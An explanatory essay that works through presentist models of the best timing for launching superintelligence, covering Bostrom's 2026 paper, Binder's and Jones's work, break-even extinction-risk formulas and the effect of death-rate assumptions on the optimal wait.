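# How models of AI timing set the extinction risk acceptable to people alive today

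## What the calculation asks and where it comes from

Researchers disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to kill everyone. A smaller literature, mostly by philosophers and economists, is about how likely that outcome would have to be before people alive today would be better off without the technology. The question arises because the technology might also help them enormously. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, could speed up medical research enough to cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing.

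In its simplest form, the problem is like a choice about an imaginary medical treatment that either everyone on Earth takes on the same day or nobody does. If it works, ageing stops and people can live for centuries, but if it fails, everyone dies that day. How large a chance of failure should people accept? Nobody would agree to the treatment if death were certain, but most people probably would if the chance of failure were one in a billion. The largest acceptable chance is somewhere in between, and it depends on how long people would have lived anyway, how long and how well they would live if the treatment worked, whether it would be safer next year, and whose lives are counted.

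### Whose lives go into the sum

Presentist counting gives weight only to the interests of people alive now, so the interests of someone born in 2090 don't count. Under this rule, extinction is bad only because it cuts short some eight billion lives. Philosophers class the rule as a "person-affecting" view, which holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody.

A second rule counts the living plus everyone who will exist whatever people now choose. In practice it gives nearly the same answer as counting only the living, for a reason the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* (2003). A decision large enough to change the course of the world also changes who has children with whom, and when, so different sperm fertilise different eggs. If superintelligence were launched in 2030 rather than 2040, different children would soon be born. A child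 born in 2050 after the earlier launch would never have existed with the later one, so the choice of date determines whether that child exists but doesn't make the child better or worse off. The rule does add fetuses and fertilised eggs that exist at the time of the decision, but they are too few to change the result much.

Both rules leave out the value of future generations. Bostrom estimated that, from an impersonal standpoint, which counts everyone who might ever live, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. The estimate follows from the fact that galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of one billion is ten million. A presentist could not accept this trade, because everyone she counts would die within the first century or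 so of the delay.

Whether a society should ever make decisions by counting only people alive today, the presentist standpoint, is a separate dispute. Bostrom (2026) adopts this standpoint only for the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and leaves the impersonal analysis for later.

### The quantities involved

The models need only a few quantities. The examples below use round numbers.

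| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk (p) | The chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone | At p = 20%, a launch kills everyone in one case out of five |
| Death rate, or hazard (m) | The yearly chance that a person dies | At 2.5% a year, about 25 people in every 1,000 die within the year |
| Remaining life expectancy | The average number of years a person still has to live | At a constant 2.5% a year, 1 ÷ 0.025 = 40 years |
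| Quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) | A year of life multiplied by a weight for how good it is | Ten years at a weight of 0.5 come to 5 QALYs |
| Break-even risk | The catastrophe risk at which launching and not launching give the same average | With 20 years left otherwise, and 80 after a success, it is 75% |

Life expectancy equals 1/m, where m is the yearly death rate, only if that rate stays constant. In that case the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and adding up that share over all future years gives 1/m. Real death rates climb steeply with age, so a constant rate is a simplification, but it lets a single number describe each side of the comparison. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years after a successful launch, which correspond to death rates of 2.5% and roughly 0.07% a year.

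Launch means the moment when people deploy advanced AI at scale, and the models treat it as one event on one date. Bostrom grants that the real process may be a series of gradual advances and deployments with no such moment. He expects the main trade-offs to apply in that case too, but he does not demonstrate that they do.

If L₀ is remaining life expectancy without a launch and L₁ is life expectancy after a success, a launch that kills everyone with probability p leaves people with (1 − p) × L₁ years on average, because failures contribute nothing. The break-even risk is the value of p that makes this average equal to L₀, which is 1 − L₀/L₁. If L₀ is 20 years and L₁ is 80, a launch needs a 25% chance of success to keep the average at 20, so the break-even risk is 75%. Only the ratio of the two lifespans matters, so the risk is the same for someone with 10 years left who would have 40 after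 a success.

### From 2003 to 2026

*Astronomical Waste* is mostly an argument for caution. The reachable universe could support a vast number of lives, and Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who count all those lives should put safety far ahead of speed. Near the end, he turned to utilitarians who care about existing people and considered two cases.

In the first case, nobody now alive survives long enough to benefit from very advanced technology. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each living person. For the six billion people alive in 2003, the total is 240 billion life-years, a loss that Bostrom placed in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

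The second case allows some chance that life-extending medicine arrives in time for people already born. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put that chance below about 1%, given how badly people forecast technology. If each year of a very long life is worth as much as a year of a short one, even a 1% chance matters a great deal. People alive today would then lose far more than 40 years in a catastrophe, but they would also lose out if progress were so slow that they died of old age first. A presentist therefore has to weigh the two risks of death, and Bostrom wrote that this should lead her to emphasise speed. The later models have the same structure, but in 2003 Bostrom included no figures for death rates or catastrophe risk, so he did not derive a tolerable level of risk.

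The argument returned in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of one part of the book, says that people alive now are in danger of dying within the century and that advanced technology may save them, so this standpoint favours speed. From the impersonal standpoint, the same part of the book said that faster progress in computer hardware looked bad because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. *Superintelligence 27* adds its own qualification that presentists should become wary of extinction again once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by some other route, because they would then have centuries to lose rather than decades. The case for speed thus rests partly on the assumption that nothing else is about to defeat ageing.

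Bostrom's 2026 paper also traces economists' work on a related problem. Robert Hall and Charles Jones pointed out in 2007 that as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less and less to their lives while extra years keep their value, so rich societies spend a rising share of income on health. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to extinction in 2020, arguing that faster growth can shorten a dangerous period in which humanity can build ruinous technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of timing that weighs a constant background risk against the risk of a single transition to superintelligence. In his model, the best time for the transition is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk.

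Jones combined these strands in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which he circulated in 2023 and published in 2024. In the paper, the tolerable risk of extinction rises greatly when AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. Tom Houlden extended the model in 2024 to cover safety gains from a pause. Bostrom reads most of the earlier work as taking the impersonal standpoint. Economists contributed tools to the presentist question for weighing longer life against money and risk.

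The 2026 paper is the fullest presentist treatment so far. The word "mundane" in its subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", means that Bostrom excludes the possibility that people live in a simulation, the moral status of digital minds, trade between superintelligences and other matters that most educated readers would find outlandish. Within those limits, he finds that even high catastrophe risks are often worth accepting. In a critical reply, the statistician Olle Häggström called the exclusive attention to people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier writing on the far future helped to found longtermism, the view that effects on distant generations matter greatly to what people should do now.

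*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* circulates in two versions. In the working paper, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version he writes "plausible". The weaker word suits the argument better, since the claim depends on assumed lifespans that nobody has observed. The forum version also opens with advice not to fixate on the specific numbers and a reminder that other important factors bear on which date would be best all things considered.

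### Roulette and surgery

People who oppose building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette. Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, did so in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They argued that building even a comparatively safe AI would mean playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber". They recommended a pause and wrote, "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence."

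The roulette comparison depends on the assumption in that last remark. A roulette player who declines to play stays healthy, and one who plays and survives gains nothing he needed, so hardly any risk is worth taking. Hunt and Yampolskiy also have two other reasons for refusing. They believe that no method of controlling a self-improving superintelligence can exist, so further research would not make a launch safe. They also think the calculation should include humanity's whole future, perhaps billions of years. A reader could reject the roulette comparison and still agree with them for either of those reasons.

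Bostrom instead compares developing advanced AI to risky heart surgery. His patient has severe heart disease and can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. A bypass operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but success would bring many healthier years. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon while living with the disease. The disease represents ordinary mortality, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. In reply to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

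Both statements could be true, but they describe different events. In the first, everyone dies together and no one follows, while in the second, today's people die one by one over about a century as their children and grandchildren grow up. For a presentist, the two differ only in how many years the living lose. For anyone who counts later generations, whether those generations exist is most of what is at stake. The surgical comparison leaves this out, because the world goes on after a patient dies in the operating theatre.

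The heart patient is also much sicker than the average person in the paper's model, who has 40 years left. A doctor would tell most people with 40 years left that they had time to see whether the operation improved. Not launching is therefore more dangerous than declining to play roulette, but less dire than this patient's refusal of surgery. The surgery comparison is still more useful for weighing the interests of people alive today, because it includes the harm of refusing, the benefit of success and the option of waiting, all of which are missing from roulette in its usual form.

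### What a break-even figure means

The treatment that offers 80 years in place of 20 has a break-even risk of 75%. If 100 imaginary worlds took the treatment at exactly that risk, everyone would die at once in 75 of them, and people in the other 25 would live 80 more years on average. The mean across all 100 worlds would be 20 years, the same as without the treatment. At a risk of 74% the mean is 20.8 years, and at 76% it is 19.2. A break-even figure shows only the point at which taking the gamble stops raising the average.

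The calculation's inputs are lifespans and, in fuller versions, quality weights and discount rates. None of these is evidence about how an AI system would behave, so the result is not a forecast. Bostrom derives a break-even risk of about 97% from his figures of 40 and 1,400 years, but the actual risk could still be 1% or 99%. Anyone who wants to use the break-even figure needs a separate estimate of catastrophe risk.

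The break-even risk is not advice either. Two options with the same average years of life can carry very different risks, and many people would refuse a 75% chance of immediate death even if accepting it slightly raised their average. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", partly because nobody controls the launch date and because attempts to shift it would have other effects. A risk below break-even shows only that launching now is better than the one alternative in the comparison. If that alternative is never launching, the same people might do better still by waiting a few years for the risk to fall.

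## Choose what launching today is compared with

The break-even risk of 97% comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever. Some critics of AI want a permanent halt, but Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a worldwide ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Someone who opposes a launch today may only want to wait until the technology is safer. When waiting is the alternative, the highest risk worth accepting can drop from 97% to 19%, or even to 1%, under the same assumptions about lifespans.

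### Now or never

The earlier break-even formula, 1 − L₀/L₁, leaves out how good the years are. To include that, multiply each lifespan by a quality weight, q0 before launch and q1 after it. With yearly death rates of m0 before launch and m1 after a success, L₀ becomes q0/m0 and L₁ becomes q1/m1. A launch today then raises the average when

p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The now-or-never threshold is the highest catastrophe risk at which launching today beats never launching. In Bostrom's main case, people can expect 40 more years of life without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. With equal quality weights, the threshold is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

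The risk p in this formula is the chance that AI kills everyone. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might leave some or all people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable p, plausibly as high as 100% on these assumptions. He adds in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies.

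A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper objected to an implication of that footnote. The formula gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a deal in which 97% of people certainly die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought people would overwhelmingly find the deal reprehensible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to the gamble, since the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the averages match, and that the deal would leave people with radically unequal lifespans. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that a calculation of average lifespan leaves out, so anyone who accepts them has to agree that the average does not settle whether a risk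 is worth taking.

### Now or later

To compare launching today with launching later, the model needs a launch date, t years from now, and an assumption about how the risk changes in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk, g, every year. With g at 10%, a risk of 50% today becomes 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. In continuous form the rate is r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk at launch is p0 × e^(−rt), where p0 is the risk today. (His later models let the rate of progress change over time.)

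Leaving quality weights aside, the average number of years that people alive today can expect is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) × 1/m1

The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second term is the share of people who survive until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the lifespan after a success.

If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, launching at once gives an expected 700 years of life with Bostrom's lifespans, which is half of 1,400. If people wait five years, 88% of them live to see the launch, which then has a 70% chance of success. Multiplying 1,400 years by both figures gives about 871 years, and the time before the launch adds almost five more. The table applies the formula to several launch dates.

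| Launch date | Share of today's people still alive | Risk at launch | Average remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| In 5 years | 88% | 30% | 875 |
| In 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| In 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 |
| In 40 years | 37% | 0.7% | 537 |
| Never | – | – | 40 |

The average rises at first because the risk is falling quickly. Later it falls, because there is little risk left to remove and people keep dying of other causes. To find the peak, differentiate E(t) and set the result to zero. The terms that all parts share cancel, which leaves

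p0·e^(−rt) × (m0 + r) = m0 − m1

Solving for t gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, its logarithm is zero or negative and the best date is today. That happens when p0 is no higher than

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

This is the now-or-later threshold, the highest catastrophe risk at which launching today is better than waiting for the risk to fall. Bostrom gives the formula for the best launch date but does not list the thresholds. With his death rates of 2.5% and 0.07% a year, the thresholds are as follows.

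| Share of the risk that each year of waiting removes | Now-or-later threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

With no safety progress, waiting can't make a launch safer, so the threshold is the same as in the now-or-never comparison. Any progress lowers the threshold. Bostrom calls safety progress of 10% a year "moderate", and at that rate launching today is the best choice only if the extinction risk is already below 19%.

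The threshold is the risk at which people gain as much as they lose by waiting one more year. At a risk of 18.6% that is falling by 10% a year, waiting gives people one more year of ordinary life, and the lower risk adds roughly 27.5 years to average life expectancy. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 81% chance of living another 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that loss is about 28.5 years, which equals the gain. At a higher risk, a year of safety work removes more danger, so waiting is worth it.

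The now-or-later threshold equals the now-or-never threshold times m0/(m0 + r), with or without quality weights. If progress is 10% a year, that multiplier is 0.19. The next table shows Bostrom's now-or-never figures beside the now-or-later figures that follow from his formula.

| Life expectancy after a success | Quality of life after a success | Now or never | Now or later, at 10% progress a year |
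|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | Same as now | 33.3% | 6.4% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 66.7% | 12.8% |
| 60 years | Ten times as good | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| 1,400 years | Same as now | 97.1% | 18.6% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 98.6% | 18.9% |
| 1,400 years | Ten times as good | 99.7% | 19.1% |

The last column can't rise above 19.2%, however large the benefit. Bostrom explains that once life after a success is attractive enough, the ordinary years before it hardly matter, and the aim becomes to maximise the chance of reaching it. People can miss it by dying before the launch or in it. A larger benefit makes both losses worse in the same proportion, so it gives no further reason to hurry. The choice between launching today and waiting therefore depends very little on whether people would live for 1,400 years or 14,000, and heavily on the rate of safety progress, which Bostrom does not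 estimate.

### How fast the risk falls, and how long to wait

Bostrom tabulates the best waiting time for a range of risks and rates of progress. Part of his table appears below, with one correction.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
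| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

For a risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom prints a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4. The printed figure is the same as the one for a risk of 80%, so it was probably a copying error. A commenter who rebuilt the model from the paper's appendix found the same discrepancy. As progress gets faster, the waits in the 95% column rise to 31 years and then fall, but the error makes them look almost flat, at 14 to 17 years, until progress is fast.

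Waits are longest when safety progress is slow to moderate, because the rate of progress affects both how far the risk should fall before launch and how quickly it falls. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold for launching is 69%. The risk is already below that, so waiting would lose more lives than it saves. At 90% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is down to 1%, but that takes less than two years. At 10% a year, the risk has to fall to 19%, which takes 9.4 years.

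The rows in Bostrom's table are too far apart to show the longest waits. For a risk of 80%, he gives 14.3 years at 1% annual progress and 13.8 years at 10%, but the best wait reaches about 20 years at around 2.5%. For a risk of 50%, the longest wait is 9.6 years, at a little under 8% progress, and for a risk of 20% it is 3.3 years, at about 24%.

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is typically under ten years unless the risk is very high and safety progress is sluggish. This fits most of his table but understates the best delay at high risk, which is about 14 to 16 years when the risk is 80% or more and safety progresses at the rate he calls moderate.

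In the model, never launching is best only when the risk is above 97.1% and isn't falling. If the risk falls at any steady rate, launching eventually becomes the best choice. For a risk that starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best launch date is 58 years away. By then, about three-quarters of the people whose interests the model counts would be dead, and the launch would still carry a 93% risk of killing the rest.

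Whenever it is best to wait, the risk that remains on the best launch date equals the now-or-later threshold. With progress of 10% a year, a world that starts with a 50% risk and a world that starts with a 99% risk both launch when the risk is about 19%, but the more dangerous world takes six and a half years longer to get there. The commenter who rebuilt the model pointed out how high these remaining risks are. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, for example, launching on the best date still has a 32% chance of killing everyone.

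In the model, waiting longer than the best date often reduces people's average remaining lifespan fairly little. The same commenter looked at a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, for which the best wait is eight months and the average remaining lifespan is about 1,120 years. Waiting 11 years instead would reduce that average by a tenth, to about 1,008 years, and lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Someone with even a moderately strong reason to avoid extinction that the model doesn't count, such as concern for later generations, could reasonably choose the longer wait.

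Under Bostrom's assumptions, people could recalculate the best wait every year without postponing the launch forever, which was another worry in the comments. They would start from a lower risk each time, so the best remaining wait would be shorter. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 36% after three years, and the best remaining wait falls from 9.4 years to 6.4. The launch would keep being postponed only if something else also changed, such as the ordinary death rate.

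### Binder's model and actors who count only themselves

Binder's model uses the same trade-off, but its only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches an aligned superintelligence, so years of life before the launch have no value of their own. Its background risk is the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. An aligned superintelligence would end that risk, and an unaligned one would cause extinction.

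If the background risk is d a year, humanity has an e^(−dt) chance of surviving until year t, and a launch that year succeeds with probability 1 − p(t). The overall chance of success is the product of the two. Each year of waiting reduces the chance of surviving until launch by the proportion d, so waiting helps only while the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger proportion, and the best date is when the two rates are equal.

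In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. When the launch risk is about 1%, another year of safety work raises the chance of success from 99% to 99.1%, a proportional gain of 0.1%, which equals the background risk. Binder wrote that he was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Under Binder's general rule, the time to launch is when the risk falls to d/(d + r). Bostrom's now-or-later threshold becomes m0/(m0 + r) when the benefit of success is unlimited, which is the same formula with a different yearly risk. Binder's example uses a 0.1% yearly risk that humanity dies out before launch, while Bostrom uses a 2.5% yearly risk that a person alive today dies before it. With the same 10% rate of safety progress, the tolerable risk at launch is about 1% for humanity as a whole and 19% for the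 person alive today. Most of the gap therefore comes from whose survival counts, and very little from disagreement about AI.

The models differ in one extreme case, where the launch risk never falls. Under Binder's rule, launching is then better at any risk short of certain extinction, because a constant background risk will eventually destroy humanity and even a tiny chance of escape is better. In Bostrom's model, the years before a launch have value, so launching is not worthwhile if the launch risk is above 97.1%.

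Binder noted that a single actor could apply his rule to its own survival instead of humanity's. A government that fears nuclear attack faces a higher yearly risk of destruction than humanity does, so it would accept more danger from a launch. With a background risk of 1% a year and the same rate of progress, the formula gives a threshold of about 9%. Binder concluded that publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity. If a technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 6%, the government launches when it would otherwise have waited, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is near 1%.

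Whether publication does harm in such a case depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have launched anyway once the risk had fallen to 9%, the technique made the launch safer. Publication does harm if, for example, a more careful developer could have kept the technique private and completed a much safer launch first. The example shows only that the effect is possible, which is all Binder claimed.

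Jones models a different choice: how long to leave a risky AI switched on before shutting it down for good (Houlden 2024, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*). Jones's results are therefore not comparable with either threshold.

### Reading 97% as an answer about waiting

A risk below 97% does not necessarily make launching today better than launching in five years, though the figure is easily misread that way. In the earlier example, where the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching today gives an average of 700 years and launching in five years gives 875.

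Bostrom rejected a similar reading in the comments. When a commenter described his model as showing that a risk of up to 97% is acceptable, he replied that putting it that way would risk being "highly misleading". He wrote that the model shows only that launching increases life expectancy up to that level of risk under the given assumptions, and that he had included the point because some opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. But his paper makes the misreading easy, because the table with the 97.1% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

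Setting E(0) equal to E(5) gives the break-even risk for a choice between launching now and launching in five years. With Bostrom's lifespans, the break-even risk is 24% if risk falls by 10% a year, 71% if it falls by 1% a year, and 12% if it falls by half each year. These figures are higher than the now-or-later thresholds because five years is not usually the best wait. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, launching today is better than waiting exactly five years, but waiting eight months is slightly better than either.

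The now-or-never comparison is still useful because Bostrom worries that a pause might become a permanent ban, even if people only meant to delay the launch. Giving the pause some chance of becoming permanent combines the two comparisons. In the example with a 50% risk, a five-year pause is better than launching today as long as that chance is below about 21%. In the example with a 20% risk, waiting eight months adds less than one year to the average lifespan, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent ban would make launching today the better choice.

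## Set the death rate without advanced AI

The death rate before launch, m0, determines how many people die of ordinary causes while waiting for a safer launch. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 more years on average. About 0.76% of people actually die each year, less than a third of Bostrom's rate. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, using the actual rate lowers the now-or-later threshold from 19% to about 6%.

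### Forty years left and 63 million deaths a year

Bostrom gets his 40 years of average remaining life by subtracting the global median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounding the result. Someone aged 30 has already survived childhood and will on average live past 73, and people older than 73 still have some years left, which suggests that 40 is too low. This hardly matters when the alternative is never launching, because an average of 50 years would lower the now-or-never threshold only from 97.1% to 96.4%.

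Converting 40 years into a yearly death rate of 2.5% gives too many deaths. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that rate means about 208 million deaths a year. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than a third as many.

Current statistics match his daily figure. IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock* gives 172,975 deaths a day, or 63.1 million a year, and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a population of 8.30 billion on July 1, 2026, so about 0.76% of people die each year. Both numbers come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), so they are not independent checks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a separate population estimate of 8.2 billion, which would make the rate 0.77%. A few of those who die are babies born during the year, whom presentist counting leaves out, so the rate among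 people alive at the start of the year is slightly lower.

Even a severe pandemic changes the yearly death rate only a little. COVID-19 raised deaths in 2020 by around five million, according to Our World in Data, which is about 0.06% of the world's population.

No constant death rate matches both the number of years people have left and the share who die each year. At a constant 0.76% a year, people would have about 130 years left on average, but they actually have around 40. Fewer than one in a hundred die each year because most people are still young enough to be at little risk.

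### Why today's rate decides whether to start waiting

Waiting gives people some more ordinary life and a safer launch, at the expense of those who die first. If h is the share of people who die each year at present, the gains and the loss are equal when

1 + r × p/m1 = h × (1 − p)/m1

Solving for p gives

p = (h − m1)/(h + r)

This is the now-or-later threshold with today's death rate in place of the long-run average. Death rates in later decades don't affect it, because the decision is only about the next few months. The table compares the thresholds under the two rates.

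| Share of the risk that each year of waiting removes | Threshold at 2.5% deaths a year | Threshold at 0.76% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 80% |
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 5% | 32% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

When safety progress is quick, the threshold falls by roughly the same factor as the death rate. A year like 2020 would raise the 6.1% figure only to about 6.6%.

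Using the actual death rate instead of Bostrom's constant rate reverses the advice for anyone who thinks extinction risk is between 6% and 19%. For example, if the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is best under the constant rate, but waiting is better under the actual rate.

### The one-year test

By the same reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.76 percentage points, because it would lead to the deaths of about 0.76% of the people now living. A month's delay would lead to about 5.3 million deaths, so it has to lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

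Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 83 million expected deaths, or 1% of 8.3 billion people. About that many people die of ordinary causes every 16 months. If the risk is 20% and a year of safety work would cut it to 18%, that year would save 166 million lives on average and lose 63 million to ordinary causes.

The test slightly overstates how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk. Some of the people who die during the year would have died in the launch anyway, and everyone else gets an extra year of ordinary life. When both are included, the delay must cut the risk by about 0.65 percentage points if the risk is 5%, and by about 0.31 points if it is 50%.

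Counting lives instead of life-years works here, even though most people who die in a given year are old, because the model assumes that a successful launch would make an 85-year-old young again and give her the same 1,400 years of life that a child would get. If treatment could not restore the very old, a death during a delay would on average take away fewer years than a death in a catastrophe, and waiting would do even less harm.

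The test requires an estimate of how many percentage points a year's delay would take off the risk, which population statistics can't provide. By this test, a researcher who thinks the risk is 50% and that another year would barely change it should prefer to launch, while one who thinks the risk is 8% and that a year of testing would halve it should prefer to wait.

### A death rate that climbs as people age

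The actual death rate is low today, but it will rise for the people a presentist counts. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) reports a UN projection that more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or higher by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* projects that the world's death rate will rise after 2026. The rate should rise much faster among people alive today, because births keep the world's population younger but add no one to this group.

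A simple curve shows what this does to the timing. Let the death rate start at 0.76% and grow by 3.7% a year, a pace chosen so that people still have 40 years left on average. The rate then doubles about every 19 years and reaches Bostrom's 2.5% after 32 years. After ten years, 91% of today's people are still alive, against 78% under his constant rate. After 80 years the order is reversed, with 2% alive against his 14%. (This is an illustration and not a demographic forecast, which would need death rates for every age and country.)

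| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, constant 2.5% | Best wait, climbing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 8.3 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 18.2 years |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 7.5 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 24.5 years |
| 99% | 1% | 35.5 years | 33.9 years |
| 99% | 0.1% | 58.1 years | 40.6 years |

Waits of up to about two decades get longer because few of today's people die in those years, while very long waits get shorter because the survivors are by then old and dying quickly. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delay is usually under ten years therefore depends on the constant death rate, at least when the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

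The mistake doesn't shorten the average lifespan much. If the death rate climbs and people launch after 9.4 years instead of 14.9, they lose about 37 years from an average of nearly 1,100, or 3%. But the earlier launch has a 19% chance of killing everyone, compared with about 10% for the later one.

A rising death rate can also make waiting worthwhile even when safety work achieves nothing. If the extinction risk stays at 95%, a constant death rate favours launching now. With a rising death rate, it is better to wait 17 years, because most people can first live through fairly safe years and then face that risk when they have less to lose.

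### Long lives without superintelligence

All of these figures assume that people who never get superintelligence live about as long as people do now, but medicine might extend their lives. *Superintelligence 27* raised the possibility of another route to a very long life, and the effect of such a route on the figures is easy to calculate.

Suppose medical research that doesn't depend on superintelligence gives an average person alive today a 50% chance of living another 1,400 years, and that she otherwise lives another 40. Her remaining life expectancy without a launch is then 720 years. A successful launch today would give her 1,400 years, so launching raises her life expectancy only if the extinction risk is below 49%. The now-or-never threshold therefore falls from 97% to 49%.

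The threshold is 97.1% multiplied by the chance that longevity medicine fails to cure ageing. A 10% chance of success lowers it to 87%, and a 90% chance lowers it to 10%. A small chance of a cure therefore makes little difference to the now-or-never comparison, while a probable cure removes most of the case for accepting a high risk. If the chance of a cure is 50%, the threshold rises to 74% when life after a launch would also be twice as good, because a launch then offers something that longevity medicine does not.

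The date of a breakthrough also matters, because people must survive until then. If a treatment that gave people 1,400 years were certain to arrive in 30 years, about 66% of today's population would live to receive it under the climbing curve, and the now-or-never threshold would be 32%. Under the constant rate, only 47% would live that long, and the threshold would be 51%. The constant rate therefore understates the value of the alternatives to superintelligence.

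Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing therapy could push the best launch date out considerably, even before the therapy exists, as long as people are confident it is coming. In his example, they expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years. They could then delay the launch for 50 years at a risk of death equal to less than ten years of waiting under present conditions, because five years at the present rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it is equivalent to 9.5 years at the present rate.

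In the running example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. About 21% of the population dies during the 50-year wait, the same share as during the 9.4-year wait at 2.5% mortality, but the risk at launch is under 0.3% instead of 19%. The best launch date comes sooner, after about 32 years, when the risk is 1.7%.

An expected breakthrough also exposes a weakness in the one-year test. When deaths are about to become much rarer, a long wait can be better than an immediate launch even though a short one is worse. If the extinction risk starts at 17% and falls by a tenth each year, and the annual death rate is 2.5% for five years and then drops by 90%, launching today gives an average remaining life of 1,162 years. Launching in five years gives 1,116, so a short delay fails the test, but launching in 20 years gives 1,183.

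One commenter on the forum version objected that Bostrom calculates the effect of a fall in mortality but never estimates how likely one is over the next 20 to 40 years. The objection is fair, because that probability could halve his headline figure. Bostrom says only that such a fall is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, and that he expects AI systems just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

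### Preserving the dead

Cryonics means storing a dead person's body or brain at very low temperature in the hope that later technology can revive them. A commenter pointed out that Bostrom's argument for gambling on superintelligence is also an argument for cryonics. A cryonics customer also accepts a high chance of failure for a small chance of a very long life, but failure doesn't kill everyone else.

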